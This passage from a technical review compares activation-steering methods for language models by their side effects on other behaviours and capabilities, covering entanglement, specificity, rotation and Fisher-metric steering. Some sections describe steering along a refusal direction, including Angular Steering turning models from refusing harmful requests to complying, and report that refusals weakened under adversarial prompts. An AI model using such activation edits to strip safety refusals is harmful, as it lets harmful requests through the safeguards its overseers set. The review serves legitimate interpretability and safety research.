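Any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had larger average side effects. The method with the strongest overall effect, A-PSR, learns a steering direction at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token. It raised the concept score, which runs from 0 to 2, by 1.2 points on the small model and 1.3 on the large one. Its side effects averaged 0.11 of each measure's range on the small model and 0.12 on the large one.

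An average of eleven measures can hide a serious loss. If steering reduced maths accuracy from 60% to zero and left the other ten measures unchanged, the average change would be only 0.055. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a million random weightings of the measures. When they drew the weightings evenly from all possible combinations, in over 99.8% of draws no method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When a few measures carried most of the weight, the figure fell to 89% on the small model and 92% on the large one.

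Steering may still be preferable to prompting for some purposes. Several steering methods made the concept appear more strongly than prompting did, though with more side effects. Users can also adjust the steering strength, accepting more side effects for a larger change.

Direct measurements on 50 of the concepts show how the simple directions compare. These results are for the 9B model, and all scores run from 0 to 2:

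| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Relevance lost per point of concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Linear probe | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

HyperSteer uses a second network to generate a steering vector from a description of the concept. Like A-PSR, it learns from how the steered model's output changes. The difference of means and the probe use only differences between activations, and both had little effect relative to the damage they caused. This agrees with the repeated finding that a direction can separate activations well but still be a poor way to change the text.

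Steering along the probe's direction may work better than this result suggests. The best coefficient on the 9B model was 5, the largest that Yang and colleagues tried, so a stronger shift might have worked better. Each probe also had only 144 training examples for an activation space with thousands of dimensions. All the single-layer methods were applied at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the small model but 48% of the way through the large one. Raj, by contrast, searched for the best layer for each behaviour.

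The task is also unusual because the methods had to include a concept in the answer even when it had nothing to do with the question, so succeeding made the answer somewhat less relevant. The loss can be small, as it was with prompting, but adding a trait such as honesty or politeness might not reduce relevance at all.

Weak shifts sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. On the small model, several methods raised MMLU accuracy at low strengths, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. One possible explanation is that shifting along a concept's direction raises or lowers a capability in proportion to the size of the shift, while more general damage grows faster and exceeds this effect at higher strengths.

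Side effects also grew when Yang and colleagues gave the models the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish without adjusting the steering. When they steered the small model with the difference of means, the gain in concept expression stayed at 0.31, so a test of that alone would have shown no change. But the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61, and the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58.

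### Entanglement between behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, concentrate on changes in other behaviours. They use 17 datasets that cover seven areas: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviours such as sycophancy, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They steer one area and measure *entanglement*, the typical size of the change in all the others:

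$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2},$$

where $P$ contains the datasets outside the steered area and $y_d$ is the model's score on dataset $d$.

Squaring gives more weight to large changes. If steering lowers one of ten scores by 30 points and leaves the other nine unchanged, entanglement is 9.5. If it lowers all ten by 3 points, entanglement is 3, although the average change is the same. Squaring also removes the sign, so an improvement counts as much as a loss. Random noise alone gives a positive value. If each measured change has a standard error of 3 points, entanglement will be about 3 even when steering does nothing.

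Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on three models. Whichever area they steered, social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most. Entanglement in the most affected area exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and was around 5% in the other two models, while entanglement in reasoning stayed below 2% throughout. ARC-Challenge, one of the two reasoning tests, is also a benchmark in Raj's budget. A budget based on such tests limits damage to abilities that steering seldom disturbs much, but it doesn't limit changes in how a model treats its users.

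The changes were also hard to predict. In versions of the experiment that reduced one type of hallucination, Gemma's political answers moved to the left and Llama's to the right, so testing one model would not have predicted the change in the other.

Siu and colleagues score each combination of method and model by dividing the improvement in the target behaviour by entanglement. For bias, 13 of the 15 scores were above 1. For hallucination, 13 of the 15 were below 1, and four of those were negative, meaning that hallucination got worse. The ratio doesn't show how large either effect was, since an improvement of 10 with entanglement of 2 scores the same as 1 with 0.2. Even so, the scores suggest that the side effects of steering, relative to the improvement, depend heavily on the target behaviour.

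### General, control and robust specificity

Not all side effects matter equally, and the most important ones may be close to the target. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call a method specific if it changes only what it is supposed to change, and they distinguish three kinds of specificity. Take a vector meant to make a model less sycophantic:

- *General specificity* means that the model stays fluent and can still do arithmetic.
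- *Control specificity* means that closely related behaviour stays intact. The model should still agree with users who are right.
- *Robust specificity* means that this related behaviour also survives unfamiliar or adversarial prompts, for example when a user who is right argues in an unusual way.

Goyal and Daumé applied the scheme to steering that stops models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. They tested five methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They concluded that the steering preserved general abilities, because only one combination of method and model had a statistically significant loss on MMLU or GSM8K.

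Goyal and Daumé are too generous in counting some capabilities as preserved. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the difference of means lowered MMLU accuracy from 55% to 48%, a loss of nearly a quarter of the above-chance score. They count this as preserved because the change wasn't statistically significant on a 500-question test. Their criterion accepts a shift unless the data clearly show harm, so small tests tend to make steering look safe. Raj's rule would reject the same setting at every budget. It requires the data to rule out harm beyond the budget, which small tests often can't do even when steering is harmless. Reporting the confidence interval would let readers apply either rule.

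Steering mostly preserved refusals of harmful requests on standard tests but weakened them under adversarial prompts in all four models. Measuring MMLU, GSM8K and fluency would not have revealed this weakening.

### When steering suppresses the wrong outputs

A method can also appear to succeed because of a side effect. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compares steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. Aggregate scores did not show this difference.

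Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of a model's answers are stereotypical, 40% contradict the stereotype and 20% are irrelevant. If steering replaces the irrelevant answers with equal numbers of the other two kinds, each kind rises to 50%. A score that combines relevance with the balance between stereotypical and contrary answers would improve, even though the model gives more stereotypical answers than before. Reporting the three shares separately would reveal this increase.

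The paper's proposed explanation is that fine-tuning makes activations more *anisotropic*, meaning that they vary mostly along a few directions. Unrelated features would then have to share those directions, so a step that changes one would also change the others. If this hypothesis is correct, it would matter for most of the evidence on steering, because researchers usually test chat models, which have been fine-tuned. Researchers could test it by measuring the cosines between the same feature directions before and after fine-tuning, and checking whether steering becomes less precise where those cosines have grown.

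## Straight shifts compared with rotations and curved paths

The shortest shift across a probe's boundary may not be the least harmful, because users care about how much the output changes, not how far the activation moves. Researchers have tried rotating activations instead of adding to them, following curved paths, and choosing the direction that disturbs the model's predictions least. The evidence for rotation is mixed, but choosing a direction by its effect on predictions has worked well in tests on verb endings.

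### Splitting a shift into rotation and length

Adding a vector usually changes both the direction and the length (norm) of an activation. Suppose the trait's direction is $(1, 0)$, the decision boundary is the vertical axis, and an activation without the trait is at $(-3, 4)$, so its length is 5. The last column shows where a rotation to the same direction would put it, with its length kept at 5:

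| Length of shift | New activation | Rotation | New length | Rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0, 4) | 37° | 4 | (0, 5) |
| 6 | (3, 4) | 74° | 5 | (3, 4) |
| 12 | (9, 4) | 103° | 9.8 | (4.6, 2.0) |

The straight shift first shortens the activation and then lengthens it. It never changes the second coordinate, which here stands for everything else the activation represents. Rotation raises that coordinate to 5 at the boundary and lowers it to 2.0 in the last row. Because rotation keeps the activation's length at 5, it can't move the first coordinate past a threshold above 5.

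The next layer normalises its input, which makes (9, 4) and (4.6, 2.0) almost identical. The difference in length still matters, because each layer adds its output to the unnormalised residual stream, and the same output changes a long activation proportionally less than a short one.

### Rotation in a fixed plane

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate activations within one two-dimensional plane. Its first axis $b_1$ is a difference-of-means direction for refusal, and its second axis $b_2$ captures how that direction varies between layers. With $P$ the projection onto the plane, steering to an angle $\theta$ gives

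$$h' = h - Ph + \lVert Ph\rVert(\cos\theta\, b_1 + \sin\theta\, b_2).$$

The rotation leaves everything outside the plane unchanged. Vu and Nguyen apply it after each normalisation step, so it changes the inputs to the attention and MLP layers without directly editing the residual stream. In the main version, they rotate only activations with a positive component along the refusal direction.

Vu and Nguyen tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters at every 10° around the circle. The models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back. Accuracy on six short benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, mostly stayed near the unsteered level and often rose above it. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy fell on all six benchmarks between 160° and 280°. They attribute this to other features that share the plane. On GSM8K, part of the fall came from correct answers in the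 wrong format.

These benchmark results are weak evidence about the effect of rotation itself. Activations from harmless text tend to have a negative component along the refusal direction, so the rule probably leaves many of them unchanged. Each benchmark also has only 100 questions, so a single score has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. When Vu and Nguyen rotated every activation, the models with 7 billion or more parameters wrote coherently at all angles, but both 3B models often wrote incoherent text.

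Vu and Nguyen found that rotation was no better than addition at changing refusal. After they tuned both methods, a classifier judged the same share of replies harmful under either one, in all six models. This is expected, because they ran the comparison in the plane that contains the activation and the refusal direction, where addition and rotation can reach the same directions. In practice, rotation has the advantage of needing only one angle between 0° and 360°, while addition needed a separate coefficient, with no upper limit, for each layer.

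Their comparison of text quality is less fair to existing methods. On Qwen2.5-7B, the perplexity of the steered text averaged 2.1 in the fixed plane and never exceeded 2.8. In the plane through the activation itself, which they use to represent existing methods, it averaged 4.8 and peaked at 33.5. But that second plane contains the whole activation, so rotating to 0° there replaces it with a pure refusal vector and erases everything else, which a moderate additive shift would never do. In the fixed plane, the step can't be longer than $2\lVert Ph\rVert$. If the part of the activation in that plane is a tenth as long as the whole activation, the step is at most a fifth of the activation's length. The fixed plane may therefore preserve fluency simply because it limits the step.

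### Rotation towards a target direction

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, rotate the whole activation towards the normalised difference of means $\mu$. If $\hat h$ is the activation scaled to unit length and $\phi$ is its angle to $\mu$, the new direction is

$$\hat h' = \frac{\sin((1-t)\phi)}{\sin\phi}\,\hat h + \frac{\sin(t\phi)}{\sin\phi}\,\mu,$$

and the method then restores the original length. At $t = 0$ nothing changes, and at $t = 1$ the activation points exactly along $\mu$.

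A gate sets $t$ separately for each token. It computes $d = -\tanh(\kappa \cos\phi)$, which is positive when the activation points away from $\mu$, and then

$$t = \alpha\,\frac{d-\beta}{1-\beta}$$

when $d$ is above the threshold $\beta$, and zero otherwise. With $\kappa = 20$, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = -0.05$, an activation with a cosine of 0.05 to $\mu$ stays where it is, while one with a cosine of −0.05 rotates by 43°. Spherical Steering is therefore both selective and norm-preserving, and either property could produce its results.

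The results on multiple-choice questions are strong. These are accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the best of three other steering methods in the middle column:

| Benchmark | Unsteered | Best other steering method | Spherical Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 34.2% | 38.5% | 50.0% |
| COPA | 83.0% | 84.0% | 95.0% |
| StoryCloze | 74.7% | 79.0% | 89.1% |
| BoolQ | 80.1% | 82.4% | 82.9% |
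| MMLU | 60.6% | 60.9% | 62.1% |
| WinoGrande | 50.8% | 51.9% | 52.7% |

The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Spherical Steering* highlights the gains of about 10 points on the first three benchmarks. The gains on the other three are about 1 point or less. COPA's test set has only 100 questions, so its gain is 11 more correct answers. Each benchmark's steering direction came from its own training questions, so the MMLU score doesn't measure the side effects of steering towards truthfulness.

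Keeping the length fixed didn't prevent damage at high strengths. You and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on the Llama-3.1-8B base model and had two judge models rate its written answers to TruthfulQA:

| Strength $\alpha$ | Multiple-choice accuracy | Truthful answers | Informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 27.1% | 37.9% | 95.8% |
| 0.5 | 33.9% | 59.2% | 91.7% |
| 0.7 | 41.6% | 86.1% | 42.8% |
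| 1.0 | 46.2% | 96.9% | 11.7% |

If $\alpha$ were chosen by multiple-choice accuracy alone, nearly all of the model's written answers would be uninformative. At moderate strengths, however, Spherical Steering improved written answers. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised the product of truthfulness and informativeness from 48.2% to 54.6%, while CAA reached 49.7%.

You et al. say that they swept hyperparameters separately for each method, but CAA had no gate. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, rotation without the gate still beat the additive methods, although the quality of the model's written answers fell sharply once $\alpha$ passed 0.6. With the gate, quality stayed stable even at $\alpha = 1$.

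They also compared rotation with CAA at equal damage, measured by how far each reduced the number of dimensions that the activations effectively occupy. Accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher with rotation. They say they disabled the gate for this test by setting $\beta = 0.999$, but in their formula that value switches off almost all steering, so they probably meant −0.999. Even at −0.999, the formula rotates activations further when they point away from $\mu$, whereas CAA shifts all activations by the same amount. If they used that formula, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rotation either.

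The gate causes a similar problem in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, which compares rotations towards several directions after matching their effects on neutral text. The gate responds differently to task text, so the matched directions received unequal interventions on that text. The paper warns against interpreting its comparisons of rotation strength in isolation.

In one closer comparison, *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) replaced its method's rotation with a matched additive update, and the rotation scored higher on the paper's main safety measure. However, if the two updates had equal length, the additive one would have turned activations less. Moving one radian along the surface of a unit sphere rotates an activation by 57°, while a straight step of length 1 at right angles to the activation rotates it by 45°.

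### Whether the length matters

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* tests the assumptions behind rotation on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes trained on unit-length activations came within one percentage point of probes trained on the original activations in all 28 cases. Probes trained only on length scored 45–58%, close to chance. You and colleagues found that average activation lengths for correct and incorrect answers differed by less than 1% at every layer. These results support the claim that these concepts are encoded mainly in the activations' angle.

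To see whether later layers use the length for something else, the study also steered. It set the cosine between each activation and the concept direction to a target $\gamma$, then multiplied the length by a factor $\beta$, unrelated to the gate threshold above. At $\beta = 1$ this is a pure rotation. The table gives results at $\gamma = 0.7$, averaged over models and datasets. The step lengths are fractions of the original activation's length and assume that it starts at right angles to the concept:

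| Length factor $\beta$ | Step length | Perplexity, relative to unsteered | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 262.5 | +2.3 points |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 151.8 | +3.5 points |
| 1.1 | 0.80 | 107.2 | +3.9 points |
| 1.2 | 0.85 | 83.5 | +4.8 points |

The longer steps did less harm. The same pattern appeared when the study compared pure rotation with addition, setting the addition coefficient for each token to reach the same cosine as rotation. For an activation at right angles to the concept, addition takes a step of 0.98 times the activation's length and increases that length by 40%, yet it caused much less damage than rotation at high target cosines. So the smallest Euclidean step that reaches a given angle isn't always the least harmful.

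But at $\gamma = 0.7$ the model is unusable at all four activation lengths, with perplexity more than 80 times the unsteered level. At $\gamma = 0.3$, the task score rose by 6.0 to 6.5 points, more than at 0.7, and perplexity was 1.69 to 1.76 times the unsteered level across the four lengths. Length therefore made little difference at practical steering strengths.

This largely reconciles the study with Spherical Steering. Both find that an activation's direction encodes the concept, but they disagree about whether to preserve length when the rotation is large. In the earlier example, Spherical Steering's gate rotated one activation to a cosine of about 0.65, close to the level at which perplexity rose sharply in the study. But the study steered every token, so the gate may keep large rotations usable.

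Two further comparisons suggest that changes in length aren't the main cause of damage. Rescaling activations to their original length after a fixed additive shift hardly changed the results. Rotating every activation towards the concept by a fixed angle also preserves length, but at high strengths it caused much more damage than the rescaled shift. One possible reason is that the first token in Llama and Qwen models has an unusually long activation. Adding a fixed vector barely turns this activation, while rotating it by a fixed angle moves it a long way.

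The study suggests that a longer activation can hold more information besides the concept. But multiplying the whole activation by 1.2 doesn't change the concept's share of it. A simpler explanation is that when an activation points in an unfamiliar direction, later layers add something disruptive to it, which has less effect if the activation is longer.

The study also moved steered activations sideways, without changing their length or their cosine to the concept. A sideways turn of 0.2 radians raised perplexity by about 22%, or by 32% to 43% when the turn followed the directions in which activations vary most. Arbitrary sideways movement therefore adds damage, but a carefully chosen movement might still reduce it.

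### Paths that follow the activations

A straight shift can fail when a model represents a feature on a curve, such as the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier. Suppose Monday is at $(1, 0)$ and the other days follow at equal intervals around the circle. The vector from Monday to Thursday is $(-1.90, 0.43)$. Adding it to Friday should give Monday, three days later, but it gives $(-2.80, 0)$, which is far outside the circle on the side opposite Monday. Rotating by three sevenths of a turn moves any day forward by three days and keeps it on the circle.

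The model processes only the point where the activation ends up, so the path matters only if the experimenter stops partway. A curved method helps if it picks a better endpoint for each starting activation, or if partial steering has to give sensible intermediate values. For example, if the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, which doesn't represent any day.

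*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) discusses two methods that learn the curve from a sample of activations. *Manifold Steering*, by Wurgaft and colleagues, fits a manifold, a smooth curved surface. *Curveball Steering*, by Raval and colleagues, uses kernel principal component analysis, which finds curved patterns of variation by first transforming the data nonlinearly. Wang and colleagues agree that both methods confirm the curvature, but argue that neither guarantees the best steering direction. A surface fitted to activations shows where they usually lie, but not how strongly the output responds to a move between them.

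A path can also bend because the method recalculates its direction as the activation moves. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes steering as a flow towards activations that are more likely to have the trait. If the classes have equal covariances, as LDA assumes, the direction is the same everywhere, so the path is a straight line along the normal to the boundary. If the covariances differ, the direction changes from point to point.

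Spherical Steering fits this description if activations with the trait cluster around $\mu$ and those without it spread evenly over a sphere. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with the method's gate, which uses $-\mu$ as the typical direction of unwanted activations. The rotation follows the shortest path on the sphere, which isn't necessarily the best path for the model.

### Distance measured by the output

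One can also measure a shift by how much it changes the model's predictions. The KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after a shift $\delta$ is zero at $\delta = 0$ and never negative, so it has no linear term there. For small shifts it is about

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\delta, \qquad F = J^\top H J.$$

The matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of the final layer's activation with respect to the steered layer's activation. $H$ is the Fisher matrix of the output, which measures how sensitive the token probabilities are to the final activation. $F$ expresses that sensitivity in terms of the steered layer's activation.

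To change a probe's logit by $g$ with the least change in the output, minimise $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ subject to $w^\top\delta = g$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$, the solution satisfies $F\delta = \nu w$. If $F$ is invertible, then $\delta = \nu F^{-1}w$, and the constraint fixes $\nu$:

$$\delta = \frac{g}{w^\top F^{-1}w}\,F^{-1}w.$$

When $F$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, this is the familiar step along the normal.

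Take the probe from the earlier example, with $w = (3, 4)$ and an activation that needs $g = 6$ to reach the boundary. Suppose the output is four times as sensitive to the first coordinate as to the second, with $F = \mathrm{diag}(0.04,\ 0.01)$:

| Step to the boundary | Shift | Length | Approximate KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the normal | (0.72, 0.96) | 1.20 | 0.0150 |
| Least output change | (0.25, 1.32) | 1.34 | 0.0099 |

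The second step turns 26° away from the normal and is 12% longer, but it changes the output by a third less. If the sensitivities were 0.1 and 0.001, the best step would move almost entirely along the second coordinate and reduce the KL divergence by a factor of about 24.

Minimising output change can go wrong when $w$ comes from a probe at the steered layer. Suppose the output doesn't depend on the second coordinate. Raising that coordinate by 1.5 then crosses the boundary without changing the text. The method can therefore select a shift that changes the probe's classification but not the output. It makes sense only if $w$ represents a change in the output that the experimenter wants.

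The Fisher step can also conflict with the covariance-scaled step, which keeps the activation close to typical values by favouring directions in which activations naturally vary. If later layers respond most to those directions, the Fisher step moves less along them to keep the predictions close to their original values.

### What FishBack tests

Wang and colleagues avoid the misleading-probe problem by defining the concept at the final layer, from pairs of words such as "run" and "runs". They then use $J$ to convert it into a direction at the steered layer. They take small steps and update the direction as the activation moves, so the path can curve. On GPT-2 Small, they recompute $F$ exactly at every step. That would take too much compute on the two 8B models, so there they hold $J$ fixed and use an approximation, which still takes a few hundred partial runs of the model per case.

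They tested three changes of verb form: third-person singular, progressive and past tense. Each method had to raise the probability of the target form, relative to the original one, to 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. At the same target, they measured the KL divergence over all other words. The table shows each method's divergence divided by FishBack's, so values above 1 favour FishBack. All values are medians, and those for the 8B models cover early and middle layers:

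| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Best of five baselines, chosen per case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| FishBack with $F$ replaced by the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

Wang and colleagues adjusted every method until it reached the same target, so the strength of the baselines isn't a concern here. But FishBack had better information, because it computed a direction for each context from the word pairs that defined the target, while the baselines used fixed directions. The last row is a fairer comparison, since both versions use the same word pairs and procedure. There, accounting for the output's sensitivity reduced side effects, with FishBack doing better in 70% to 87% of cases.

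FishBack's advantage was no longer statistically significant at the deepest layers tested in the two 8B models, about three quarters of the way through each model. Wang and colleagues had predicted a smaller gain there because $F$ is closer to treating all directions equally. On GPT-2 Small, FishBack kept its advantage at every layer.

They argue that testing more concepts couldn't weaken the theoretical result, because under the second-order approximation a straight Euclidean step never reduces model quality less than FishBack's step does. That is true by construction, since FishBack minimises the loss in quality that the approximation predicts. But tests on three verb forms can't show whether the approximation holds for steps large enough to make a model honest or less toxic.

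KL divergence also ignores what tokens mean, so swapping "big" for "large" can raise it as much as swapping a correct number for a wrong one. Because it is measured only on the next token here, it doesn't capture whether small errors build up over a long answer. A stronger test would steer a trait such as honesty to the same level along the normal and along the Fisher direction, then compare the model's accuracy on tasks such as GSM8K.
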